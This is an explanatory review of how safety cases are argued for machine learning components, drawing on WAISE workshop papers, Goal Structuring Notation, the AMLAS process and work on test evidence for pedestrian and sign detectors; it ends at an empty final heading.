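# Safety arguments for machine learning in the WAISE workshop papers

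## Safety cases, and why machine learning makes them hard to write

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write them for trains, aircraft, cars and medical devices, and in some of these industries a regulator must find the argument convincing before a product can enter service. The International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE) has met every year since 2018 alongside SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety. Some of its papers deal with how to write a safety case for a system with a machine learning component, which is a part that learned its behaviour from data. An example is the software that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images.

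An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property, such as security or reliability, in a stated setting. A safety case is an assurance case in which that property is safety. Its conclusion applies only to the stated setting. For example, a van that is acceptably safe on a paved road may tip over on a slope with its load to one side, so a safety case for the road doesn't show that the van is safe on the slope.

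"Acceptably" also needs a definition, since no car is free of risk. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, an article from outside the WAISE series, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) suggest a principle that regulators already use, "globally at least equivalent", under which a system with machine learning should be at least as safe overall as a system without it, or as a human doing the same job. They offer this as the most practical answer for now and doubt that a fixed one exists while the technology is changing so fast.

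The company that builds or operates a system normally writes its safety case, because that company has the design documents and test records. An independent assessor may then check the argument, and a regulator or customer decides whether to accept it. The Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021) offers guidance to an argument's owners, authors, readers and approvers. One practical reason to draw the argument as a diagram is that authors usually want a particular answer, and in a long prose report they can easily obscure a weak step, sometimes without noticing.

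### A small example in Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram language for assurance cases that came out of the University of York in the 1990s. Its boxes hold claims, reasoning steps and references to evidence, and its arrows join each claim to whatever supports it. Take a detector that triggers a car's emergency brakes when it finds a pedestrian in the camera image. A very small argument for it could have these parts (the figures are only for illustration):

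- Top goal: the detector is acceptably safe for triggering the emergency brakes on city streets, in daylight, at up to 50 km/h.
- Strategy: argue separately over each way in which a wrong answer from the detector can hurt someone.
- First sub-goal: the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in the car's path.
- Second sub-goal: false alarms make the car brake hard less than once in 100,000 km.
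- Assumption: the camera is clean and correctly aligned.
- Evidence for the first sub-goal: the report of a test on 50,000 labelled street images.

In Goal Structuring Notation, a goal is a claim. The German research institute fortiss, which has published a machine-readable version of the notation, defines it as a true-or-false proposition that the author asserts. "The detector works well" does not qualify, because it is unclear what would make it false. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* likewise calls for single, unambiguous statements.

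The strategy is the easiest step to get wrong. Suppose the detector finds every pedestrian but sometimes reports a pedestrian half a second late. Both sub-goals could then be true and the top goal false, because the author overlooked the danger of late detection. To guard against this, an author can attach a justification to the strategy, such as a hazard analysis that found only missed pedestrians and false alarms. Dong and colleagues derive their component-level figures from such analyses. They start with a safety target for the whole system, search systematically for hazards, and then work out how reliable each part has to be using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes and their probabilities.

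GSN calls an item of evidence a "solution". According to a guide from Adelard, a firm that makes software for drawing these diagrams, the solution box usually summarises a report and links to it. The guide defines an assumption as a proposition that has no support in this argument. For example, the argument may assume that the camera is clean because another team is responsible for cleaning it. If the assumption is written down, a reader at least knows whom to ask. GSN also has context boxes, which define terms. "Pedestrian" needs one to settle whether a person pushing a bicycle counts, and "city streets" needs one too.

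Origin Consulting's *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011) describes how to build such a structure from the top down. The author first identifies the goals and their basis, then chooses a strategy and gives its basis. The example is still unfinished by this method, because the second sub-goal has nothing under it. A reviewer can also object to what is already there, and fortiss includes an element for this, the defeater, which can challenge a goal, a strategy, an assumption or a piece of evidence. "The 50,000 images contain almost no wheelchair users" would be a serious defeater for the test report.

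### Where learning from examples breaks the usual reasoning

For ordinary software, most of the evidence comes from engineers specifying what the software must do, programmers implementing it, and testers and reviewers verifying the program against the specification. The specification for a car's braking software, for example, might require full braking within 100 milliseconds whenever an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance. A reviewer can find the lines of code that do this. A tester can try one distance just below the threshold and another just above it, and has good reason to expect the untested distances on each side to give the same result as the tested one, because the code treats them the same way. The safety argument then needs only two claims, that behaviour meeting the specification is safe and that the program meets the specification.

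Nobody can write the equivalent specification for "pedestrian". The organisers of the first workshop observed in their call for papers, CPS-VO's *WAISE 2018*, that machine learning was replacing system modelling and programming as the way to fit a machine to its surroundings. Developers collect images, people mark the pedestrians in them, and a training algorithm adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network (often millions of them) until its answers agree with the marks. The marked images serve as the specification, but they cover only the situations that somebody photographed. They may not show whether a person half hidden behind a bus, or a life-size figure on a poster, should count as a pedestrian. Engineers can still set a requirement on the error rate, as the first sub-goal does, and test it, but an error rate does not specify which images the detector must get right.

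Reading the program does not help much either, because a reviewer who opens a trained network finds arrays of numbers and no line that deals with pedestrians. The 2018 organisers called this "inscrutability" and thought it especially troublesome in combination with autonomy, where no human is left to catch a mistake. The DAIES Workshop's *Call for Papers* (2026), from a neighbouring workshop at SAFECOMP, likewise describes AI models as often opaque and non-deterministic. A trained image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same image every time, but its pattern of errors across different images looks random to an engineer, so Dong and colleagues write of "apparent" non-determinism.

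This unpredictability also means that testers cannot assume a network that is right about one input will be right about similar ones. A change to an image too small for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Formal verification, which proves mathematically how a program behaves, can sometimes establish that no change below a certain size will alter the network's answer to one particular image. Dong and colleagues see two difficulties with relying on it. The solvers that produce such proofs work poorly on large networks and large inputs, and once one adversarial example has been found, a yes-or-no result does not show how robust the network is. Since almost no network will withstand every small change to every image, Dong and colleagues would rather know what proportion of inputs go wrong and whether it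 is below an acceptable limit.

So the claim in the safety case becomes a probability, and a probability of error depends on which inputs arrive. Dong and colleagues use a measure called the probability of misclassification per random input. For a finite set of possible inputs it comes to

P(error) = Σ p(x) · e(x)

where the sum runs over every possible input x, p(x) is the chance that x is the next input in use, and e(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Training fixes e. The world fixes p, which reliability engineers call the operational profile.

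Suppose the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in ordinary daylight and 1 in 100 when the camera faces a low sun, and that 1% of the pedestrians in the test images appear in low sun. The measured miss rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 2 in 10,000, which is well within the limit set by the first sub-goal. If the same car, with its network unchanged, drives in a northern city in December, where low sun affects 30% of the pedestrians it meets, the miss rate rises to 0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.01. That is about 31 in 10,000, or three times the limit.

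A difference like this between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. In the example, testing did not reveal the problem because the test images have the same gap as the training images. This is common, since developers often draw both from one collection. The usual first defence is to write down the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the detector, these are city streets, daylight and speeds up to 50 km/h. This domain excludes night driving, and the car can switch the function off after dark. But low December sun is still daylight, so the shift happens entirely within the permitted conditions, and a safety case that lists those conditions without stating how often each occurs will not account for it.

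Conventional software also has an operational profile, and Dong and colleagues point out that testing according to the profile is established practice for such software, backed by industry standards. If the brake controller's profile is wrong, the specification and readable code still give some reason to trust the controller in untested situations. Engineers have much less evidence of this kind for the detector. Deployed systems do meet untested situations. In DSN 2026's *DSML 2026*, the organisers of a separate series on dependable machine learning contrast research under controlled assumptions with real use, where distribution shifts and accidental faults are common hazards.

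According to EasyChair's *AISafety 2021*, the call for papers of another workshop outside the WAISE series, the technical foundations and assumptions of traditional safety engineering are inadequate for systems that use AI. That seems too broad. The pedestrian example still needs a hazard analysis, a top goal and a strategy, and the brake controller still has a specification that a tester can check. But for one component, whoever writes the safety case can no longer argue from "it meets its specification" to "it behaves safely", and has to find something to replace that step.

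### The WAISE workshops

The first WAISE took place in Västerås, Sweden, on 18 September 2018. Its organisers came from the French research institute CEA List, the IT company Atos and the universities of York and Bath. Their call for papers ranged from certification and runtime monitoring to the trolley problem and the weaponisation of AI. The 17 papers listed in dblp's *37th SAFECOMP Workshops 2018* (2018), a bibliographic record of the proceedings, are similarly varied. They include one by Rob Ashmore and Matthew Hill on training data and distribution shift, and another on a moral machine for autonomous weapons.

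The ninth WAISE workshop met in Valencia on 22 September 2026. Springer publishes the papers in its Lecture Notes in Computer Science series, in one volume with those of the other SAFECOMP workshops. According to SafeComp 2026's *Workshops at SafeComp*, full papers are currently 6 to 12 pages long, and at least three independent reviewers assess each one. Twelve pages can hold the outline of an argument and perhaps an example, but not a complete safety case for a real vehicle.

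Safety arguments take up a modest part of the WAISE programme. None of the 17 titles from 2018 mentions a safety case, an assurance case or an argument. The British Library's *Computer safety, reliability, and security* (2019) lists 13 WAISE titles for 2019, of which two do, one on confidence arguments for evidence of performance in automated driving and one on "continuous argument engineering". The count is highest in 2020, at four of the 11 papers in dblp's *39th SAFECOMP Workshops 2020* (2020). Ernest Wozniak and colleagues offered an argument pattern, a reusable template with blanks to fill in, for systems with machine learning components. Gesina Schwalbe and colleagues worked on the argument for neural networks that perceive the road, Francis Rhys Ward and Ibrahim Habli worked on a pattern for interpretability, and John Birch and colleagues worked on an argument for the safety of a car's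 intended functionality. Schweitzer Online's *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2021 Workshops* (2021) lists ten titles for 2021, and two concern safety arguments, one for perception functions in automated driving and one on the safety case framework of Uber's self-driving unit.

After that the count drops to zero for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Researchr lists 12 papers for 2023 and nine for 2025, and Schweitzer Online lists 11 in *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2024 Workshops*. The 2025 papers are mostly about testing, monitoring and generative AI. They include a modular testing framework, a detector for outlying inputs, a study of one-pixel image defects and a method for making language models harder to jailbreak.

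The decline is poor evidence that authors lost interest, partly because counting by title misses some relevant papers. A 2024 paper on machine learning for railways has a section on managing the safety case, and another from that year defines a safety contract, which specifies what a component guarantees as long as stated assumptions hold. Competition from neighbouring workshops is a more important factor. SAFECOMP has often hosted two others that welcome argument papers, ASSURE (on assurance cases) and SASSUR (on system assurance). Neither appears in the volumes for 2020 and 2021, and WAISE had six argument papers across those two years. SASSUR returned in 2022, and its programme included a paper on an argument pattern for safety performance indicators in 2024 and one on a safety argument fragment for automated driving in 2025. Competition cannot be the whole explanation, because both workshops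 met in 2019 and WAISE still had at least two argument papers that year.

The counts also don't amount to a trend up to the present, because Schweitzer Online's *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2022 Workshops* (2022) and SafeComp 2026's *Conference Scientific Program* list those years' workshops without their papers. The main conference in 2026 did cover the subject, though the following two contributions are not WAISE papers. Jan Reich and Ioannis Sorokos presented a position paper on the credibility arguments that safety cases for automated driving need, and Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby spoke on probabilistic confidence in assurance arguments.

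## How the argument is divided into claims: published patterns and AMLAS

An argument pattern is a template for dividing a safety case's top claim into smaller ones. In Goal Structuring Notation, curly brackets mark the parts to fill in for each system. Patterns save work and spread good practice, but Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous. Three WAISE papers from 2020 contain patterns, and each divides the problem differently.

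### Three patterns from WAISE 2020

*A Safety Case Pattern for Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Wozniak, Cârlan and colleagues, 2020) stays closest to conventional practice. It addresses a gap in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, which can serve as the basis of a safety case but does not deal with machine learning. The pattern's top claim is that a machine learning component correctly implements its safety requirements. Whoever writes the safety case supports this claim by arguing that engineers split the requirements correctly into sub-requirements and that the component meets them. They also argue that the developers collected suitable data, chose a suitable design, and implemented and trained the model properly. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from records of the development work. Wozniak's team tried the pattern on a system for avoiding pedestrians.

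This follows the standard's reasoning about hardware and software, so a car industry assessor should find it familiar. It also has the same difficulty with specifying "pedestrian", so a component can implement every written requirement and still fail on images that none of them covers.

Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues (2020), in *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, begin with what tends to go wrong in neural networks. Their top claim is that the risk from four known insufficiencies is low enough. One is the network's black-box nature, which keeps people from following how it reaches an answer. Another is simple performance issues, such as poor results in rain because few training images show rain. The other two are incorrect internal logic, as in a network that has learned to expect a pedestrian below every traffic light, and instability, where a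 slight change to an image flips the answer. From these they derive three goals:

- The network performs safely across the situations that engineers can describe in words. Its overall performance must be good enough, and so must its performance on each safety-critical subset, for example by weather, by the pedestrian's age or by how much of the person is hidden.
- The network applies the right logic. It must represent the relevant features internally and reason correctly from them. Engineers can check this formally against stated rules, or extract the features and reasoning and inspect them.
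- The network's answers are stable under small, realistic disturbances, such as fog, dust on the lens, faulty pixels or a deliberate attack.

The argument has no separate goal for the network's black-box nature, which does harm indirectly by making inspection and the choice of test cases harder. Three kinds of evidence support the argument: good practice while building the network, mechanisms elsewhere in the system that reduce the reliance on it, and testing and analysis of the finished network. Schwalbe and colleagues want all three because they think testing alone cannot give enough confidence, and good practice cannot make up the difference while there is so little experience of neural networks in automated driving. They leave open how much each method contributes. They also concentrate on wrong detections, although they recognise late and early ones as hazards, so an argument that used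 only this pattern would repeat the omission in the braking example.

Evidence that a network's internal logic is right is hard to get. Schwalbe (2022) developed one way to get it in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper. A small linear model, trained on a few labelled examples, uses the output of an inner layer to locate a concept such as "eye". Engineers can then check whether the network follows rules like "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". In experiments on object detectors, these checks found a substantial share of errors, though Schwalbe notes that other gaps in the evidence remain.

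Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, examined one property, whether people can understand how a model works. As it stands, this property is too vague to use as a goal. In *Interpretability requirements*, a guidance page from the University of York, Ward asks what needs explaining, when and to whom. Developers mostly need to understand the model's overall logic to predict where it will fail, while an accident investigator needs to know why the system made a particular decision.

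A paper from a neighbouring workshop, SafeAI, shows how such a claim can be linked to evidence. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) divides "the model is sufficiently interpretable" into three claims: that the developers specified the interpretability requirements correctly, that training produced a model transparent enough to meet them, and that an evaluation demonstrates this. Even a complete argument of this kind covers only part of a safety case. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concludes that explanation methods are valuable but not sufficient alone to assure safety. An explanation may reveal that a detector relies on traffic lights to find pedestrians, but somebody still has to correct the detector and show that the correction worked.

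### Is a list of weaknesses enough?

In 2021, safety engineers writing outside the WAISE series objected to arguing from a list of insufficiencies because nobody can show that the list is complete, and because the list does not determine how good a measurement has to be. For example, a developer can report that its tests reached 90% neuron coverage, meaning that the test inputs activated 90% of the network's internal units, but neither experience nor experiment links that number to a level of safety.

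Their alternative starts from the question of what risk is acceptable, and splits the argument into two claims. The first is that the component meets a fixed numerical target, with a stated level of statistical confidence. The second is that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that developers have taken every further safety measure whose cost is reasonable for what it achieves. A safety case needs both claims. For example, a sign recogniser that gets one stop sign in 200 wrong may be the best that current technology can do, and still be far too dangerous for a driverless car.

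For example, a warehouse vehicle might have to recognise when a person gestures for it to go first. The target might be that it wrongly sees this gesture in no more than one of N cases, with N derived from a comparison with human drivers. Only tests on fresh, representative data can support the claim that the vehicle meets this target. Work on the design and training supports the other claim. For that work, developers don't need to preset a threshold for each measure, and they continue until further effort brings little improvement.

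This deals with the threshold problem better than with completeness, because one number, tied to an acceptable level of risk, replaces many arbitrary ones. The engineers argue completeness by going through the phases of a component's life, from specification to operation. They can show that they have covered every phase more easily than that they have found every weakness, but they can still overlook a useful measure within a phase. The numerical target can also be very hard to demonstrate. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) warns that innovative systems may never be built if test results alone must show that the target is met, and offers an argument structure that adds evidence related to operation.

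In *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), also from outside WAISE, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues keep the list of concerns and try to make each one checkable. A team of safety, AI and domain experts selects the relevant concerns from published lists, breaks each into goals and attaches "verifiable requirements", each of which is either met or not. Their example is the component of a driverless regional train that marks which pixels of a camera image show the track.

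To guard against inaccurate labels in the training data, the requirements include a knowledge test for the people who do the labelling and a human check of a set percentage of labels. Developers also train the same kind of network once on accurate labels and once on deliberately corrupted ones, and the difference in performance on a clean test set must stay below a limit. For synthetic images, they compare the network's performance and internal activity on real and synthetic images. They exclude deliberate attacks on the images because these are extremely unlikely according to the train's risk analysis, and experts must approve that argument.

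Every branch now ends in a yes or a no, but experts still have to choose the limits, and Schnitzer and colleagues have no general method for doing so. Users can add new concerns, and Schnitzer and colleagues call for a search for unknown conditions that degrade performance, but they admit that it is hard to show that the list is complete. They also concede that dealing with all the concerns gives no estimate of the probability of harm. The list is therefore more useful for helping engineers decide where to look than for deciding whether the system is safe enough, and a safety case could reasonably combine it with a numerical target.

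### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York process for building the safety case alongside the model. It grew out of the 2020 SafeAI patterns by Picardi and four colleagues, who all wrote the 2025 article with a sixth author. The top claim in the patterns is that the model satisfies its safety requirements in a defined setting. The patterns also mark six assurance claim points, where the author must explain why a reader should trust the requirements, the data, the model or the test results. Two of the five, Ibrahim Habli and Richard Hawkins, had already used confidence arguments at WAISE with Burton and colleagues (2019).

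The 2020 paper left the argument about deployment largely to future work. AMLAS, which York first published as guidance in 2021, has a pattern for it and another for defining the scope. Paterson and colleagues give the current form:

| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs | Claim to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of system, environment and component | Safety requirements for the component | The component satisfies these requirements in the defined environment |
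| 2. Safety requirements | Outputs of stage 1; system and environment descriptions | Measurable requirements for the model; validation results | The measurable requirements preserve the original ones, and the model satisfies them |
| 3. Data | Model requirements | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; validation results | The data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model |
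| 4. Learning | Model requirements; development and internal test data | Model; development log; internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | Model and its requirements; verification data | Verification results; justification of the data | The model satisfies each requirement on inputs not used in development |
| 6. Deployment | Model; system and environment descriptions; details of the hardware and software | Log of assumptions; platform validation and integration test results | The component still satisfies its safety requirements inside the system |

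The stages need not run strictly in order. If a test fails in stage 5, the team may go back to collect more data or change a requirement.

Paterson's team illustrates the process with a camera-based detector for stop signs. In scoping, engineers estimate how many signs a careful driver would miss per 1,000 miles, how many signs the car will meet in that distance, how many video frames will show each sign, and how far away the car must begin to brake. They arrive at three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres, the chance of reporting a sign that does not exist must be below 1% per frame, and reported positions must be within 1.2 metres of the true ones. The wording of the first requirement matters because, if engineers average the 95% over all signs, a detector could pass while missing one sign in 20 in every frame, and the car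 would drive past that sign without stopping.

Stage 2 turns these requirements into something developers can measure on a model, which in the example is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. The detector must also reach 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. A model could reach this score without meeting the requirements, because an average can hide a failure on one of them and the fit of a box in an image does not measure distance in metres. Paterson and colleagues therefore ask developers to show that a model with this score meets all three original requirements. They list the choice of precise metrics as an open question. The objection about thresholds also applies to AMLAS, because it shows an author where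 a number needs justifying but cannot supply the number.

In stage 3 the data must have four properties, which come from an earlier survey by Rob Ashmore, Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson:

- Relevance: the data represent the environment and the system in which the component will work. If the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, developers must remove the signs that British roads do not have.
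- Completeness: the data cover the conditions named in the robustness requirements. The six features in the example allow 1,728 combinations, and the developers need samples of every viable one. They find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones.
- Accuracy: errors from collecting, processing and labelling the data stay within set limits. A labeller must draw the box around the whole stop sign, for instance, even when something hides part of it.
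- Balance: each class has enough examples. The developers merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs.

Some of these repairs need their own argument. The network may respond differently to synthetic rain than to real rain, a concern listed for the driverless train. After the merger, the detector can no longer tell one wildlife warning from another, and someone has to show that this does not matter for safety.

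The data go into three sets. Developers train and tune the model on the development data and compare candidate models on the internal test data. They must not see the verification data until they have a final model, since a model adjusted to fit that data would look better than it is.

The main evidence from stage 4 is the development log, which records each design choice and the reason for it. The log supports claims that the type of model, its parameters and the development process are appropriate. In the example, the team reuses a network from a self-driving truck, reasoning that trucks and cars encounter similar scenes. Training produces several models that meet the requirements, and the team picks one by weighing missed signs against false alarms.

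For verification, independent testers deliberately use data with more than the usual share of difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. The failure rate on these data is therefore not the failure rate on the road. The author must argue that the results are good enough, that the test data suit the requirement and that the test equipment resembles the real platform. For some properties, mathematical proof can supplement testing. In the example, a tool called DeepCert finds the density of fog at which the detector stops meeting its requirement, and the author then argues that normal driving will not involve fog that thick.

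Deployment can invalidate earlier verification results. The stop sign detector runs on a small computer in the car, with software that stores the network's internal numbers less precisely, so the team repeats the verification on that hardware. The team also records its assumptions about the inputs and plans how to detect when they fail. Monitoring during operation may trigger a switch to another component or mode. Clinical use of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed hazards that the original analysis had missed, such as a correct diagnosis with too little of the tissue marked, and the team had to revisit stage 1.

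### AMLAS in use

SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, is the application closest to the braking example. Markus Borg and colleagues wrote its safety case using AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues report that the SMIRK team stressed the importance of context and safety requirements, especially in combination with evaluation in simulation, and found that AMLAS helped them work systematically through repeated revisions. The SMIRK safety case shows that people outside York can complete the process. The York team particularly values such outside studies because its own evaluation of whether AMLAS is practical and produces clear safety cases is still in progress. Engineers can stage dangerous encounters in simulation without endangering anyone, but the results apply to real roads only as far as the simulated scenes resemble them.

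Hawkins and colleagues applied all the AMLAS stages to a wildfire alert system and built the argument around the two hazards of missing a real fire and reporting a false one. Festor and colleagues used AMLAS for the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Defining the scope and safety requirements was a major challenge, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers first had to agree on what counts as unsafe treatment for such an uncertain condition.

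AMLAS mainly addresses models trained on labelled examples, but the AI Clinician learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Bragg and Habli considered the safety of reinforcement learning at the first WAISE in 2018, and AMLAS-RL (2025) extends AMLAS to cover it. AERoS, presented at WAISE in 2023, extends AMLAS to robot swarms, and work from 2026 deals with driving models that combine vision, language and action.

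General-purpose models are even harder to fit into this approach. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) find that existing patterns, including the one by Wozniak and colleagues, do not cover abilities that emerge unexpectedly, tasks without an agreed right answer or systems that keep changing. They point out that many applications depend on a language model that another company maintains and may update without notice. AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage after an update, but they can do so only if they know the model has changed.

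## Whether data and test results support the safety claim

Much of the evidence for a machine learning component comes from its training and test data. *Boxing Clever*, a paper by Rob Ashmore and Matthew Hill from the first WAISE in 2018, presents techniques for finding gaps in a training set. The techniques need no special hardware.

### Looking for gaps in the training data

Ashmore and Hill treat each training example as a point whose coordinates are its measurements, or features, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They put a box around each example and count how many others fall inside. If n examples were spread evenly across d features, a box with sides of length l would hold about n × l^d of them, and Ashmore and Hill choose l so that this is 1 or 10. An example alone in its box is an outlier, and may be a rare case or a recording error. They also compare the most and least crowded parts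 of the data. In their experience, a ratio below 100 is reasonable, and one above 1,000 may need special justification.

They also search for large regions with no examples by starting from a random point and growing a box until examples block it on every side. In the Iris data set of flower measurements, one such box takes up more than a quarter of the space, because no flower in the set has petals that are both long and very narrow. An iris expert has to judge whether such flowers don't exist or nobody collected any.

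A variant finds boxes that contain only one class. In a set of handwritten digits, one box held more than 57% of the 6s and no other digit, yet took up less than 0.5% of the space. Testers can test the model on new inputs from this box, and should worry if it often classifies them as something other than 6.

The same geometry provides a simple way to monitor for distribution shift. A single input is suspicious if it lies well outside the range of the training data or deep inside an empty region. For a batch of inputs, engineers draw nested boxes around 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the training examples and count how many new inputs land in each of the five resulting layers. Suppose, for illustration, that the training set is very large and the layers receive 150, 180, 200, 210 and 260 of 1,000 new inputs, instead of about 200 each. According to a chi-squared test, the probability of getting such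 uneven counts by chance is around one in a million. The inputs have almost certainly shifted, though the model may still handle them well. The test would miss a shift within a layer, because the counts would stay the same. Ashmore and Hill accept this loss of information and suggest that the test could prompt a slower, more detailed check.

This approach is harder to apply to camera images. If a box is meant to hold 10 of 10,000 examples, each side covers 3% of a feature's range when there are two features and 65% when there are 16. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so each side covers 99.9% of the range and the box barely narrows any single value. Ashmore and Hill leave large image sets to future work and suggest first compressing the images into fewer features. The result would then depend on whether the compression kept the information that matters for safety, such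 as whether the sun is low. The boxes are also little help in checking whether the labels are right, so they mainly help with two of the four data properties in AMLAS, completeness and balance.

### From a test score to a probability

In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (WAISE 2019), Burton, Gauerhof and three colleagues, from Bosch and the University of York, examined what must be true before a good score on test data supports a claim about performance on the road.

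They begin with a safety contract, which lists assumptions A about the inputs and guarantees G that the model must meet whenever the assumptions hold. For every possible input i and model M, the contract requires

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

For the pedestrian detector, the assumptions A might include a clean camera, and the guarantees G might require a box within a few pixels of the pedestrian's true position. Testers can also use the contract to search for inputs that satisfy A but violate G. The claim in the safety case is only that the model meets its guarantees with a high enough probability.

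The top claim of their argument pattern is that the model achieves the required performance in a defined operating environment. Six assurance claim points mark where this argument needs further support:

1. The assumptions about the operational design domain and the neighbouring components are valid.
2. The performance required of the model is enough to make the whole system safe.
3. The training process, type of model and settings produce a model that meets its requirements.
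4. The training data are sufficient for this.
5. The test data are sufficient to support the performance claim.
6. The results obtained from the test data are sufficient to support it.

At each point the author supplies a confidence argument. Burton (2023) explains in the seminar slides *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* that this separates arguments about the product from arguments about the safety argument itself. For example, "the detector passed 99.95% of its tests" is about the product, while "these tests resemble real streets" belongs in a confidence argument.

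Points 5 and 6 concern the step from a score to a probability, which Burton and colleagues write, in slightly simplified form, as

E(s) > MeasurementTarget ⇒ ρ(G(i, M(i))) > ContractPerformance

Here s is a sample of test inputs, E(s) is the score on that sample (such as the proportion of tests passed), and ρ is the probability that the model meets its guarantees on an input it receives in use. Both the sample and the inputs received in use must satisfy the assumptions. In words, if the score on a sample exceeds a target, the probability that the model meets its guarantees exceeds the required level.

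Nobody can derive the right-hand side of the arrow from the left by logic alone, even though the arrow looks like a logical implication. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, which is not a WAISE paper, calls the inference a "leap of faith" that developers should make as small as possible. The probability on the right depends on the operational profile, as the miss rate did in the low-sun example. Burton writes that nobody can perfectly characterise this profile for a system as complex as automated driving, so any failure rate from testing is an approximation.

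The 2019 paper names four conditions that make the step from evidence to the safety claim more credible. Burton and colleagues checked whether ordinary testing on a data set and formal verification of robustness to small changes in an image meet these conditions.

| Condition | Testing on a data set | Robustness analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The sample can reveal faults | Measures overall performance, but can miss a systematic weakness and is poor at finding robustness problems | Finds faults caused by the kinds of change that the analyst specifies |
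| The sample is representative | Probably has the same biases as the training data, and may lack rare dangerous cases | Searches exhaustively around each chosen image, so the result depends on the choice |
| The measure is relevant | Failures on realistic images point directly to weaknesses, if the test conditions match those in use | Has an unclear relation to overall performance |
| The result extrapolates to all inputs | Limited by the size and distribution of the data | No clear method |

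Neither kind of evidence meets all four conditions, and Burton and colleagues conclude that existing evaluation methods have only limited value for a safety case. They hope that a combination of them will be convincing, and their formula extends to several measurements that must each reach a target. Adding measurements helps less if they all use the same images. If the test set has no images with low sun, neither the accuracy score nor any robustness analysis that starts from those images will cover it.

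The contract also doesn't cover inputs that violate its assumptions. *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024), from the neighbouring SASSUR workshop, adds a separate claim for that case. In its example, a car that reads traffic signs must detect that its camera is outside its operating range and switch the function off. The overall probability of safe behaviour is then an average of the two cases, weighted by how often each occurs. If the assumptions hold 98% of the time, and the system behaves safely in 99.9% of those cases but only half of the others, the total is 0.98 × 0.999 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 98.9%. Roughly nine-tenths of the failures come from the 2% of cases that the original contract leaves out.

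### An experiment with half-hidden pedestrians

Burton and colleagues tried out their conditions on one requirement, that the detector should find partly hidden pedestrians, for instance those behind a pushchair or street furniture. The usual evidence would be a good score on a test set that includes such people. The researchers looked inside the network to see whether such a test set was likely to expose the relevant faults.

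They trained SqueezeNet, a small image-recognition network, on CityPersons, a collection of street photographs with marked pedestrians. Such a network contains feature maps, grids of numbers that show where in the image a learned pattern occurs. The team chose ten maps that responded mainly to the lower part of the body. They then covered the lower half of every pedestrian the network had detected in 383 test images from Munich. They counted a map as active if its average value over the lower half of the pedestrian's box was higher than its average over the whole map.

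One map's activation fell from 84.63% without the mask to 5.0% with it, the largest drop. The other nine maps started between 80% and 86% and fell to between 14% and 25%. These percentages appear to be the share of cases in which a map counted as active, not the strength of its response.

Counting errors would not have revealed this. Two detectors could miss the same number of pedestrians in a test, one because it depends heavily on seeing legs and the other because it does badly in poor light. They would need different repairs and different further tests. A detector that depends on legs could still score well on a test set in which parked cars hide only a few people's legs. Burton and colleagues therefore treat the result as a reason to doubt how well the test set reveals faults, and as a guide to finding weaknesses and retraining the network.

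However, the experiment does not measure how many half-hidden pedestrians the network misses. The team selected these maps because they respond to lower bodies, so one would expect a large drop when the lower bodies disappear. The network might still find the person using other maps, which may respond to heads and shoulders. The experiment also covers only people the network had already detected, which leaves out the hardest cases. To test the requirement itself, the team could have run the detector again on the masked images and counted the misses, then done the same with heads and left sides covered.

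### How many tests without a failure are enough?

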